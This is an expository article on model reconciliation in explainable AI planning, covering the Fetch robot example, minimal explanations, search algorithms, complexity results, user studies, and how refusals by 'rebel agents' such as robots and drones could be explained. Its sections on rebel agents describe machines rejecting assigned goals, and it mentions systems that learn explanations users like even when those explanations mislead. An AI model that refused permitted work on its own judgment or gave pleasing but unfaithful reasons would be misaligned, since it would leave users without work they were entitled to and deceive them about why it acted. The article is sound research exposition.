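# Model Reconciliation as a Framework for Explaining AI Refusals and Disagreements

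## What model reconciliation is and what it asks of an explanation

Model reconciliation is an approach in artificial intelligence that treats an explanation as a correction to what a person believes about an AI agent and its task. The agent compares its own model of the task with the person's understanding of that model, finds the difference that made its decision look wrong, and tells the person only as much of it as they need. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced the approach in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) for robots that plan their own actions. It remains in use, and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes it as a natural and effective way to explain plans to people. Model reconciliation could also help AI systems explain why they refuse requests or disagree with users, if its explanations are honest, minimal and checkable.

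### The Fetch robot

The 2017 paper uses the Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm and an adjustable torso, as an example. The Fetch has to tuck its arm and lower its torso before it drives, because otherwise it may topple over. Its plan for carrying a block from one place to another has four steps: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put down the block. A person who does not know about the balance problem expects three steps and sees no reason to tuck the arm. The explanation only needs to tell the person that moving requires a tucked arm. Once they know this, they can see that the three-step plan would not work, and the robot's plan looks right.

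The robot and the person each work from a planning model, a description of a task used to reason about what to do. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book on this line of research, writes such a model as ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is the list of facts that can be true or false, such as "the arm is tucked". A is the set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can carry it out, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. I is the starting state, G is the goal, and C gives the cost of each action. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from I to G, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A plan is optimal if no other plan costs less.

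Two models matter in the Fetch case. The agent's model, M<sup>R</sup>, is what the robot takes to be true of the task. The human's model of the agent, M<sub>h</sub><sup>R</sup>, is what the person believes the robot's model to be. Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan needs explaining when

C(π, M<sup>R</sup>) = C\*(M<sup>R</sup>), but C(π, M<sub>h</sub><sup>R</sup>) > C\*(M<sub>h</sub><sup>R</sup>).

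If every action costs one unit, the Fetch's plan costs 4 in both models. That is the lowest possible cost in the robot's model, but the person's model allows a plan that costs 3. Chakraborti and colleagues assign an infinite cost to a plan in any model where it fails to reach the goal, so the same condition covers both plans the person thinks are wasteful and plans they think are impossible. The mismatch can come from any part of the model. The person may be wrong about the robot's goal, the current state of the world, or how an action works.

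A model update is one added, removed or corrected item in the person's model of the agent, and an explanation is a set of these updates. An explanation is complete if the agent's decision is also the best one in the person's updated model. The two Fetch models differ in three places. The person does not know that moving requires a tucked arm, that it requires a lowered torso, or that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The first update is enough to make the four-step plan the best one in the person's model, so the robot can leave out the other two.

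### Against soliloquy

Planning systems could explain themselves before 2017. Chakraborti and colleagues write that most of them justified a plan in terms of the system's own state, actions and goals, on the assumption that this would also help the person. They call this a soliloquy. It can help an engineer who is debugging the planner and knows its model well, but most people who deal with a robot have a different model in mind.

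A soliloquy about the Fetch would explain each step of the plan: grasping puts the block in the hand, tucking makes it possible to move, and moving changes the robot's position. This account includes the fact the person lacks, but it also includes several the person already knew, without marking which is new. With four steps, this hardly matters. For larger problems, Sreedharan and colleagues point to proofs of optimality with gigabits of supporting detail, which another program can use but a person cannot.

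The 2017 paper took its alternative from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who had described explanations as typically contrastive and as favouring some beliefs over others. A few months later, Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gave a much fuller account, based on a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and called the alternative the foil. They rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and are content with one or two causes selected from many. People who give explanations also fit them to what they think the listener believes. Miller illustrates the foil with an imaginary program that classifies small animals. If a user asks why it labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle, the explanation is that the animal has eight legs, while a beetle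 has six. This wouldn't help a user who had expected an octopus, which also has eight legs.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, explain how their framework, model reconciliation, has these three properties. It is social because it starts from the person's beliefs, selective because it looks for the smallest sufficient set of updates, and contrastive because it shows that the plan is at least as good as the foil. When the person names no foil and asks "why this plan?", the framework treats every other plan as the foil, so a complete explanation has to show that the agent's plan is the best one, not just that it works.

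There is some evidence that people explain plans to each other in this way. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a study in which participants had to explain a route to a teammate whose map might differ from theirs. When asked to keep the information to a minimum, most gave the smallest complete explanation. In another study, participants judged whether a simulated robot's routes through a building were valid and optimal, and could ask for details missing from their floor map. Most judged correctly. Both studies used maps, which make it easy to see how a blocked corridor affects a route. Neither tested whether people accept such explanations when they have a stake in the decision or reason to doubt the facts.

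### Explaining, or doing what the person expects

An agent can also avoid the need to explain by choosing a plan that makes sense in the human's model of it, which researchers call explicable behaviour. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) compares this with explanation in a search-and-rescue task. A human commander directs a robot from outside the scene, and both begin with the same map. The robot then finds that debris blocks the shortest path. It can clear the debris and go the way the commander expects, or take the best open route and tell the commander that the shortest path is blocked.

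Clearing the debris takes time and effort, and leaves the robot with a worse plan according to its own model. Sometimes the robot cannot do what an onlooker expects. The Fetch, for example, might fall over if it skipped the tucking. Explaining lets the robot follow its best plan, but the explanation takes effort to send and, more importantly, to understand.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, showed how an agent can weigh these costs while it plans, instead of settling on a plan and explaining it afterwards. In the later book the total cost of a plan π together with an explanation E is

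α · (cost of π) + β · (cost of communicating E) + γ · (how odd π still looks after E),

where α, β and γ are weights that the designer chooses. In the book's own version of the rescue task, if each fact is expensive enough to communicate, the best choice is to clear a passage through the rubble. If communication is cheap, the robot does better to take its preferred route and explain. The formula covers one task at a time. Over a longer period, explanation has an advantage that the formula leaves out: it corrects the person's picture of the agent, whereas acting as expected leaves the false belief in place to cause trouble again.

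### Understanding a decision and agreeing with it

Model reconciliation updates the human's model of the agent, which is the person's picture of the agent. Kambhampati distinguishes this from the human's own model, which is what the person believes and wants for themselves. An agent needs an estimate of the human's own model to help with the person's goals or keep out of the way, and an estimate of the human's model of the agent to know what the person expects it to do. The 2017 paper uses "the human's model" to mean the person's picture of the robot.

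Suppose the commander in the rescue task wants the blocked path cleared because stretcher crews will need it later. The robot reports the debris and takes the other route. The commander now understands that the detour was the best plan given the robot's goal and costs, but may still think the robot should have cleared the path. The explanation has met every requirement of model reconciliation, and the disagreement remains. The Fetch example doesn't show this possibility because the person and the robot both want the block in the right place and the robot upright. Once the person understands the plan, they have no reason left to object to it.

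### Honest, minimal and checkable

An explanation is honest if it meets three conditions. The agent must believe the claims in it. The explanation must be faithful, meaning that it names what actually produced the decision. It must also not mislead by omission.

The original framework guarantees the truth condition by requiring every model update to agree with the agent's model. Chakraborti and colleagues note that a planner without this requirement could give explanations that are false according to its own model.

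Faithfulness corresponds roughly to what Sreedharan and colleagues call soundness. In their example, if a system denies a loan and gives the lack of collateral as the reason, one would expect it to reverse its decision when the applicant produces collateral. They distinguish soundness from user satisfaction, and warn against systems that learn which explanations make users happy, since people can be satisfied with a misleading account that tells them what they want to hear. Faithfulness is almost automatic for a classical planner, because the plan and the explanation derive from the same explicit model. It is much less certain when one process makes the decision and another composes the reason.

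Omission is harder to judge, because whether a gap misleads depends on what the person will use the explanation for. The Fetch's one-fact explanation leaves out the torso, which doesn't make it a worse answer to "why did you tuck your arm?" But a person who then drove the robot by hand, with the arm tucked and the torso raised, could still tip it over. Chakraborti and colleagues regard the freedom to withhold detail as useful, and compare it to doctors telling patients less than they tell colleagues, and to schools teaching Newton's physics before Einstein's.

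A minimal explanation is the complete explanation with the fewest model updates, which the agent finds by searching through the models between its own and the person's. Which explanation is minimal depends on the person's model, so an engineer who has worked with the Fetch needs none. The number of updates is only a rough measure of difficulty, since one unfamiliar fact can take more effort to absorb than three familiar ones.

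An explanation is checkable if the recipient or a third party can test it without taking the agent's word. The 2020 survey comes close to this when it describes an explanation as something that lets the person verify that the foil fails or is no better than the agent's plan. This checks the agent's reasoning, but it requires a person who can do that reasoning too. The 2017 paper assumes that the human can plan as well as the machine, which is reasonable for four steps and a block but not for a large logistics problem. The facts need a separate check. In the Fetch case, a doubter could consult the robot's user manual, which Sreedharan and colleagues cite on how the arm and torso move together. To test faithfulness, someone could, for example, produce the collateral and see whether the decision changes.

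### Why a refusal is a harder case

A refusal is a decision not to carry out all or part of a request. A robot that cannot do what its user asks presents a similar case. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) built a system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that answers questions such as "why can you not grasp the apple?". A language model compares the question with the robot's records. It checks whether the records include that kind of object, whether the action is possible, whether the robot has located the object in the scene, and whether a precondition is missing. It then reports the mismatch it finds.

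If the robot explains that it cannot open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the system corrects the robot's model. This departs from the standard framework, which, according to *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024), assumes that the agent's model is correct. In the drawer example the robot is wrong, and the user would have adopted its mistake if the explanation had persuaded them.

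A system that could comply but declines raises two further difficulties. It cannot avoid explaining by acting as the person expects, because it has decided against that action. Its reason may also be a rule or a priority rather than a fact about the world, and a person can accept that the system follows a rule while rejecting the rule itself. In the terms used above, the human then has a correct model of the agent but has not changed their own model.

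A person whose request is refused also has less evidence afterwards for judging the explanation. Someone who doubts the Fetch can watch it carry the block across the room without falling over, which supports its explanation. After a refusal, the requested action never takes place, so the person cannot see whether it would have caused harm or failed as the system said.

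## How the smallest sufficient explanation is computed

An agent computes an explanation from its own model of the task (M<sup>R</sup>), the human's model of the agent (M<sub>h</sub><sup>R</sup>), and a plan π\* that is optimal in its own model but not in the human's. Chakraborti and colleagues call this the model reconciliation problem. They assume that the agent already has the human's model, written in the same planning language as its own, so the agent only has to work out what to tell the person.

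Let M̂ be the person's model after some updates. In any model M, the gap between the agent's plan and the best available plan is C(π\*, M) − C\*(M). The 2017 paper defines an explanation as a set of updates that makes this gap smaller, and a complete explanation as one that closes it, so that C(π\*, M̂) = C\*(M̂). For the Fetch robot, the gap is one step before any updates.

A person may also name a foil, π̂, and ask why the agent did not choose it. For this case, *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) requires only that the agent's plan reaches the goal in M̂ and has a lower cost there than π̂. A complete explanation has to do more, even for a person who doubts only that the agent's plan is possible. After they learn that it works, another mistake in their model may still make a different plan appear to have a lower cost.

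### Models as sets of features

Chakraborti and colleagues rewrite each model as a set of features, one for each fact in the starting state, each fact in the goal, each precondition and effect of an action, and each action's cost. For example, the requirement that the Fetch tuck its arm before driving becomes the feature "move has precondition hand-tucked". An explanation is a path from the person's set of features towards the agent's, changing one feature at a time.

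Each edit to the person's model either adds a feature that the agent's model contains or removes one that the agent's model lacks, so it brings the person's model one step closer to the agent's. The order of the edits doesn't affect the resulting model. If the two models differ in n features, there are 2<sup>n</sup> models to consider, including the original two.

The Fetch models differ in three features, each present or absent, which gives eight models. The person's model lacks all three: the arm rule (moving requires a tucked arm), the torso rule (moving requires a lowered torso) and the tuck effect (tucking the arm also lowers the torso). The Fetch can also crouch, which lowers the torso without tucking the arm. If every action counts as one unit, the eight models compare as follows.

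| What the person has learned | Shortest plan in their model | The robot's four-step plan | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 steps | Works, but is too long | No |
| Arm rule | 4 steps | Works | Yes |
| Torso rule | 4 steps | Fails | No |
| Tuck effect | 3 steps | Works, but is too long | No |
| Arm rule and torso rule | 5 steps | Fails | No |
| Arm rule and tuck effect | 4 steps | Works | Yes |
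| Torso rule and tuck effect | 4 steps | Works | Yes |
| All three | 4 steps | Works | Yes |

A person who has learned only the torso rule thinks that the robot should crouch instead of tucking its arm, and that its actual plan would leave it unable to move.

### Four kinds of explanation

The simplest method is to give the person every difference between the two models, which Chakraborti and colleagues call a model patch explanation. It is always complete, and later facts cannot invalidate it because the person already knows all the differences. But it can be very long.

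A plan patch explanation gives only the differences that concern actions in the plan. It is quick to compute but may be incomplete. If the person also believes that the Fetch can throw the block to its destination, a plan patch doesn't correct this belief, because throwing is not part of the robot's plan. The person still sees a shorter way to do the job. A plan patch can also include facts that the person doesn't need. For the Fetch, it contains all three differences.

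For the Fetch, the minimally complete explanation (the minimal one described earlier) is the arm rule alone, but learning one more true fact can invalidate it. Suppose the person later reads in the manual that the robot has to lower its torso before it moves. They don't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so they now think the robot must crouch as well as tuck its arm. The robot's plan, which looked one step too long before the explanation, now looks impossible to them.

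A minimally monotonic explanation has the fewest updates needed to be complete and to stay complete whichever of the remaining differences the person learns. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of the torso rule and the tuck effect. The table shows that the arm rule and the tuck effect would also work, so there can be more than one such explanation. The paper's pair leaves out the arm rule, so a minimally complete explanation is not always part of a minimally monotonic one, though it never has more updates.

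The paper's pair also shows that a complete explanation can leave the robot's choice unexplained. A person who knows only the torso rule and the tuck effect would think crouching is as good as tucking the arm, since either lowers the torso in one step. The explanation is still complete because no plan is better than the robot's.

The table below compares the four kinds of explanation, using the ratings in the 2017 paper, and adds their sizes for the Fetch. A question mark means that the computation may take a long time.

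| Explanation | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute | Updates for the Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | No | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Model patch | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Minimally complete | Yes | Yes | No | ? | 1 |
| Minimally monotonic | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | 2 |

Monotonicity matters most when an agent explains many decisions to the same person. In a later user study, Chakraborti and colleagues point out that the minimally complete explanation of one plan can make an earlier plan look wrong again. Several explanations can also be equally short, so size alone doesn't determine which is best. Sreedharan and colleagues mention an experiment in which people interpreted logically equivalent explanations differently and tended to prefer those about the effects of actions.

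### Searching through the models

To find a minimally complete explanation, Chakraborti and colleagues use A\*, a standard search algorithm that always examines the cheapest candidate first. Each candidate is a version of the person's model, and its cost is the number of updates it contains. For the Fetch, the search could go like this:

1. It starts with the person's model and no updates. A planner finds a three-step plan, so the robot's plan is not optimal. The search puts three new candidates in its queue, each with one update.
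2. It tries the tuck effect. The shortest plan still has three steps, so the search queues the pairs that include the tuck effect.
3. It tries the torso rule. The robot's plan doesn't work in this model, so the search queues the pairs that include the torso rule.
4. It tries the arm rule. The robot's plan works, and the planner finds nothing shorter than four steps. The search stops and returns the arm rule as the explanation.

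The search tries every update on its own before any pair, so it cannot miss a shorter explanation. Trying the arm rule first would have taken two calls to the planner instead of four. To save time, the search starts with differences that concern actions in the agent's plan or in the plan the person would currently expect. This saves no time in the Fetch example because all three differences concern such actions. A designer can also penalize some updates more than others, for example because they are harder to understand, without changing the algorithm.

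The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts instead from the agent's model and removes as many facts as it can while the plan stays optimal throughout. Removing either the arm rule or the torso rule leaves the Fetch's plan optimal, but removing both does not. The plan fails without the tuck effect, so the search skips every larger set of removals that includes it. The search can therefore remove only one fact, and the two that remain are the explanation.

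Checking whether the plan is optimal in each model takes up most of the computation in both searches. The 2017 paper approximates this check with three faster tests. First, the agent's plan must reach the goal in the updated model. Second, the plan's cost must be lower than before the update, unless the update has ruled out the plan the person expected. Third, each action in the plan must produce something that a later step or the goal needs. A plan can pass all three tests without being optimal, so the explanation may be incomplete.

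### The same idea in logic

A decision doesn't have to be a plan for this method to work. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* represents the two models as knowledge bases, or sets of logical formulas. The agent's knowledge base, KB<sub>α</sub>, entails some statement φ, meaning that φ must be true if everything in KB<sub>α</sub> is true. The person's knowledge base, KB<sub>h</sub>, does not entail φ. An explanation consists of formulas ε<sup>+</sup> taken from KB<sub>α</sub> and formulas ε<sup>−</sup> taken from KB<sub>h</sub> such that

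(KB<sub>h</sub> ∪ ε<sup>+</sup>) \ ε<sup>−</sup> entails φ.

In other words, the person adds some facts and gives up others until the decision follows from what they believe. The paper's example is

KB<sub>α</sub> = {a, ¬a ∨ b, ¬a ∨ c}

KB<sub>h</sub> = {¬a, ¬a ∨ b}

where the agent has to explain b. Suppose that a means "the corridor is blocked", b means "the robot takes the detour", and c means "the robot reports the blockage". Both sides accept that the robot takes the detour if the corridor is blocked, but the person thinks it is clear. The explanation adds a and removes ¬a.

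The removal is necessary because, in classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement. If the person believed that the corridor was both blocked and clear, it would follow that the robot takes the detour and also that it doesn't.

The definition doesn't require the smallest explanation. An explanation that also included the rule about reporting the blockage would satisfy it. To find small explanations, the paper's algorithms assume that φ is false and look for formulas that contradict this assumption. "The corridor is blocked" and "if it is blocked, the robot takes the detour" together contradict "the robot does not take the detour". Removing either formula would end the contradiction, so the explanation needs both, and the person already has one of them. For larger problems, the solver collects the smallest sets of formulas whose removal would end the contradiction. It then looks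 for the smallest set that includes at least one formula from each of them.

Removing false beliefs is harder than the corridor example suggests. An earlier logic-based version (Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh, 2021) defined explanations as additions only, and its algorithm removed a person's belief only when the two knowledge bases contradicted each other. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati, 2022) shows that this can leave a harmful belief in place. If a person believes an action has an effect it doesn't have, and the agent's plan never uses that action, the algorithm may find no contradiction. The false belief can still make a shorter plan seem possible, as with the belief that the Fetch can throw the block.

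They also criticise the earlier version for showing first that a plan works and then that it is optimal. An update that makes the plan work may also make better plans possible in the person's model, and the agent then needs further updates to rule them out. A search that considers both requirements together can avoid this.

### Sizes and running times

Chakraborti and colleagues tested their searches on three standard planning domains: BlocksWorld (stacking blocks), Rover (planetary exploration), and Logistics (deliveries). They created the person's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the agent's model, and ran four problems in each domain on a 12-core computer. The 2021 journal paper repeats the measurements.

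| Domain | Differences between the models | Updates in a plan patch | Minimally complete explanation | Minimally monotonic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 4–8 | 2–3 updates, 12–127 seconds | 3–5 updates, 305–1,101 seconds |
| Rover | 10 | 9–10 | 1–2 updates, 13–105 seconds | 1–2 updates, 2,018–3,801 seconds |
| Logistics | 5 | 5 | 4–5 updates, 71–100 seconds | 4–5 updates, 9–14 seconds |

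The search can leave out more in some domains than in others. In Rover, one or two updates out of ten were enough, while a plan patch included nearly all ten and still did not guarantee completeness. In Logistics, almost every difference mattered. This also made the monotonic search fast, because removing a single fact usually spoiled the plan, leaving few combinations to try. In BlocksWorld, the monotonic search had to examine 32 to 128 of the 1,024 possible models.

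The approximate search usually returned explanations of the same size as the exact search did. In two of the Logistics problems, it returned three updates, although a complete explanation needs five. It took about 36 seconds instead of almost 100, but those two explanations would have left the person with reason to think another plan was better.

Running times rose steeply with the number of differences between the models. In a separate BlocksWorld test, the exact search for a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds on one problem when the models differed in three places, and 6,850 seconds (nearly two hours) when they differed in ten. On the easiest problem, the time rose from 2 to 48 seconds. All of these tests used artificial misunderstandings. Real people's mistakes probably don't resemble random deletions, so the explanation sizes may not carry over to them.

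### Why short explanations are hard to find

An agent can list every difference between the two models in time proportional to their size. Finding a short explanation is much harder. Sreedharan and colleagues proved that deciding whether a plan has a complete explanation with exactly k updates is Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete.

Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> is a class of problems where the task is to decide whether there is some x such that a condition holds for every y, and a computer can quickly check the condition for any particular x and y. Here, x is a choice of k updates, y ranges over all plans shorter than the agent's, and the condition is that the updates make the agent's plan work and the shorter plan fail. "Complete" means the problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Sreedharan and colleagues showed this by turning logical formulas of the form "there is an X such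 that, for every Y, φ holds" into explanation problems. The updates set the values of X, the actions in a plan set the values of Y, and a shorter plan succeeds only if it makes φ false.

An explanation problem comes with a plan already supplied, which limits the length of the alternatives. Deciding whether a plan exists within such a limit is NP-complete, so finding the shortest explanation of a plan is harder than finding a plan of the same length, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. Without a length limit, planning can be harder than explanation, because deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete and PSPACE contains all of Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>.

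These results describe the worst case. *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* (Sreedharan and Bercher, 2026) examines how different methods perform on ordinary test problems. One of the paper's methods, based on Stackelberg planning, turns the search into a contest between a leader and a follower. The leader chooses k updates to the person's model, then carries out the agent's plan. The follower wins if this plan fails or if the follower can find a shorter one. Updates that leave the follower no way to win are a complete explanation.

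Sreedharan and Bercher compared the leader–follower method with three others on 100 problems, with a 30-minute limit for each. In every problem, they had made five random changes to the starting state. The leader–follower method solved all 100, as did a plain breadth-first search, which tries each update alone, then every pair, and so on. A logic-based method solved 70. The fourth method, which makes a planner run through every shorter sequence of actions, solved 18.

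The plain search was also the fastest on 10 of the 20 groups of problems, with average times between 2 and 50 seconds. Sreedharan and Bercher think it did well because the shortest explanations averaged only 1 to 3.6 updates, depending on the group. Five differences also give only 32 possible models. The results are encouraging for small misunderstandings, but they don't show how well the search would work when a person's model differs from the agent's in dozens of ways.

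### A person who can plan as well as the agent

All these methods keep the 2017 paper's assumption that the person can plan as well as the agent. A person given the arm rule still has to work out that the three-step plan fails and that no other three-step plan would work. In a larger problem, they have to repeat the check that takes the computer most of its time. Sreedharan and Bercher note that verifying that a plan is optimal is coNP-complete, which means no known method is quick in every case.

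If the person cannot do this, a complete explanation may leave them unconvinced. They may also accept it because they trust the agent, in which case it has not helped them check anything. The agent can also misjudge when an explanation is needed, because a person may fail to notice that a plan is wasteful according to their own model, or may doubt a plan that their model supports.

Sreedharan and colleagues suggest two ways to relax the assumption. The agent could treat a plan as explained once its cost in the person's model is within a margin δ of the lowest possible cost. It could also compare the plan with a limited number of alternatives the person is likely to consider. With a margin of more than one step, the Fetch would not have to explain its plan, which is only one step longer than the one the person expects. This would suit someone who doesn't mind a little waste, but someone curious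 about the extra step would not learn the reason for it.

### What people did with the maps

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the theory with people in the two map studies mentioned earlier, which they first reported in 2018. Both studies simulated a search-and-rescue task in which rubble had changed a building's layout, so the robot and its human commander had different maps.

In the first study, participants played the robot. Each saw the correct map, a planned route and a teammate's faulty map, and had to mark changes on the faulty map to convince the teammate that the route was correct and optimal. They did this for 12 routes. Twelve participants could mark as much as they liked, and another ten had to use as little information as possible. The researchers excluded five others who misunderstood the instructions. The participants were students aged 18 to 29, and each received $10.

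Participants who could mark as much as they liked mostly gave model patches, which list every difference between the maps, although Chakraborti and colleagues had expected them to leave out irrelevant details without being asked. Only those who had to be brief favoured minimally complete explanations. Few in either group gave plan patches. The researchers suggest that participants gave full lists because the lists were short and there was no time limit. Minimal explanations may therefore be better suited to situations where communication takes a lot of time or effort than to people's ordinary habits.

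The study could not show that people naturally explain plans by correcting each other's models, because the researchers had shown participants how to mark changes on a map. Participants could also add comments, and many did. Some compared the route's cost with that of particular alternatives, which spares the listener some of the planning that a bare list of updates requires. Participants generally agreed that map changes were necessary to explain a route, but were less sure that the changes were sufficient.

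In the second study, 27 participants aged 19 to 31 played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's route and had to say whether it was the best one or just one that worked. They earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could also ask for an explanation, for a 5-point deduction, or skip the map without losing points. To discourage guessing, the researchers warned of a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible route, although none of the routes were impossible. Participants received $10 and could earn up to $10 more, depending on their score.

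Participants who asked why the robot's route was best were randomly given either a minimally complete explanation, a model patch, or a plan patch. Most of them judged the route correctly, even on maps where the plan patch could show that a route worked but not that it was the best. Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased.

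These results come only from people who chose to ask. According to the theory, a person should want an explanation whenever the robot's route looks worse than another on their own map. Participants didn't ask in about 40% of these cases. They also asked in about a third of the cases where the route was already the best on their map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the missing requests mainly to people's limited ability to reason about the routes, and the unnecessary ones partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution. Whatever the reasons, comparing the two maps poorly predicted when a particular person would ask.

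The first version of the study also measured how much route cost rose when the robot avoided explanations. Chakraborti and colleagues found that the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 updates to explain. Routes that already looked best on the commander's map needed no explanation, but their average cost was 16. Compromise routes had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one update. The number of cases behind these averages is uncertain, because the first version reports 382 cases in which a route needed explaining, but 27 participants with 12 maps each could have produced at most 324. The published version omits these counts.

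## From explaining a plan to explaining a refusal

The Fetch can justify its four-step plan by showing that the plan works and that nothing shorter does. An agent that refuses a request has no plan to point to. It has to show that every way of meeting the request fails, including ways the person hasn't thought of. If C\*(M) is infinite when no plan in model M reaches the goal, a refusal of this kind needs explaining when

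C\*(M<sup>R</sup>) = ∞, but C\*(M<sub>h</sub><sup>R</sup>) is finite.

A complete explanation is then a set of model updates that makes C\*(M̂) infinite too. Refusals based on rules also fit this definition if the model represents a forbidden action as one the agent cannot take. Refusals based on priorities or acceptable risk fit less well, because the agent could do what the person asks.

### Reasons for refusing

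Researchers often call machines that can refuse "rebel agents". In *The AI Rebellion*, Aha and Coman (2017) define them as agents that can object to or reject goals and courses of action assigned by others. In *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents* (2018), Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues collected six good reasons for an agent to rebel. The first two columns of the table give their reasons and examples. The other two add an interpretation in terms of the planning model that is not in the paper.

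| Reason | Example | Part of the model that differs | How a person could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differing information | A robot helping to move a box sees a dangerous obstacle behind its human partner | Starting state | Look at the world |
| Competing goals | A robot is mapping an area for a supervisor when a teammate asks it to move an obstacle | Goals and their priority | Look up its assignments; for the priority, observe its conduct in similar cases |
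| Ethical conflict | Someone orders the robot to harm a person | Limits on actions, or the cost of bad outcomes | Look up the rule; if the agent weighs outcomes instead, observe its conduct |
| Impasse | The battery is too low, or something blocks the way | Starting state, or the conditions of an action | Look at the world |
| Task violation | The destination lies outside the permitted area | Limits on the task | Look up the rule |
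| Safety | To meet a deadline, a drone would have to fly too fast to avoid trees | Effects of actions, including risks | Look at the hazard; observe how much risk the agent accepts elsewhere |

The reasons overlap. For example, an impasse the person doesn't know about is also a case of differing information. Aha and Coman argue that unequal access to information is usually the underlying cause of rebellion, which supports treating refusals as differences between models. But they count the agent's motivation as information. A person can check for an obstacle by looking, but can only infer a motivation from how the agent responds to similar requests.

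Goals can also compete when they all come from one person. *Rebel Agents That Adapt to Goal Expectation Failures* (Mohammad, Cox and Molineaux, 2020) describes a simulated gardening robot that has to kill invasive plants and preserve native ones. Its herbicide also kills plants on neighbouring squares. In one example, the robot kills one native plant this way, then refuses to spray an invasive plant with two native neighbours and informs the person. It achieves three of its five goals, while an obedient robot achieves two. A person who doesn't know how far the herbicide spreads would need that fact to understand the refusal, and could then check the neighbouring squares on a map.

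### Conditions for accepting an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, started from the opposite question: what must be true before a robot accepts an order? They gave five conditions:

1. **Knowledge:** the robot knows how to do the task.
2. **Capacity:** it is physically able to do it.
3. **Priority and timing:** it can do the task now.
4. **Social role:** its role obliges it to do this.
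5. **Permissibility:** the task violates no norm.

Their software's reply depends on which check fails. If the robot has no script or plan for a task, it replies that it doesn't know how to do the task. If the fourth or fifth condition fails, a function looks up the facts responsible and builds a reply from them. Briggs and Scheutz wrote this function by hand for particular cases and wanted a more general one.

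The fourth condition has no place in the planning model ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩, and none of the six reasons matches it. In the software, a supervisor can give most orders, but only an administrator can give certain reserved ones. A person could therefore know everything about a task and still not understand a refusal, because the missing fact concerns their own authority. The five conditions, in turn, ignore costs, as Dannenhauer and colleagues point out. A robot using them couldn't refuse an order on the grounds that carrying it out would be much more costly or risky than the person had assumed.

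Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the system with a small humanoid robot at the edge of a raised surface. A person orders it to walk forward. Its sonar detects no support ahead, so it refuses and gives that as the reason. When the person repeats the order, the robot replies that walking forward is unsafe, because it now has information about the edge and a rule that lets it refuse any action that might harm someone, including itself. The person then promises to catch it. The rule allows exceptions, so the robot obeys the next order to walk.

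The person probably learned nothing new from the robot's reasons, since anyone standing nearby could see the edge. But the robot did not know that someone would catch it. Giving its reasons was still useful because it showed the person what would change the decision. However, Briggs and Scheutz describe no check on whether the promise to catch the robot is true, so a careless or malicious person could persuade it to walk off the edge. The demonstration was a proof of concept, and they had not yet evaluated the replies with users.

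### A drone that refuses a delivery

Dannenhauer and colleagues use the example of a drone that carries a package past a stretch of water and returns, while its operator is elsewhere. In one version, the drone takes a longer route because it treats flying over water as dangerous, and the operator, who doesn't know this, asks why. In another, a fire blocks its way and it runs low on fuel, so it flies home over the water after all. The drone still makes the delivery in both versions, and the paper gives no battery figures. The version below uses invented numbers and an absolute ban on flying over water, so that the drone has to refuse.

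The direct round trip uses 8 units of battery, and the detour around the water uses 14. The operator believes that the drone is allowed to fly over water and that its battery holds 16 units. In the drone's model, the rules forbid flying over water and the battery holds 10 units.

| What the operator has learned | Direct trip (8 units) | Detour (14 units) | Is the refusal explained? |
|---|---|---|---|
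| Nothing | Possible | Possible | No |
| The water rule | Forbidden | Possible, with 2 units left | No, the drone could go around |
| The battery level | Possible, with 2 units left | Too long | No, the drone could go straight across |
| Both | Forbidden | Too long | Yes |

The minimally complete explanation therefore has two updates. If the drone mentions only the rule, the operator can reasonably tell it to go around the water. If it mentions only the battery, they can tell it to take the shorter route. Each reason is true, but either one alone makes the refusal look like a mistake. The operator can check the rule in the regulations and the battery level on its gauge.

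The delivery would be possible if the drone had permission to cross the water or a battery with at least 14 units. Planning researchers call such changes "excuses". An excuse can be shorter than an explanation because it only has to make one route possible, while an explanation has to show why every route fails. It can also leave the person puzzled, since an operator who hears only that the drone needs 14 units still doesn't know why it can't make the 8-unit trip.

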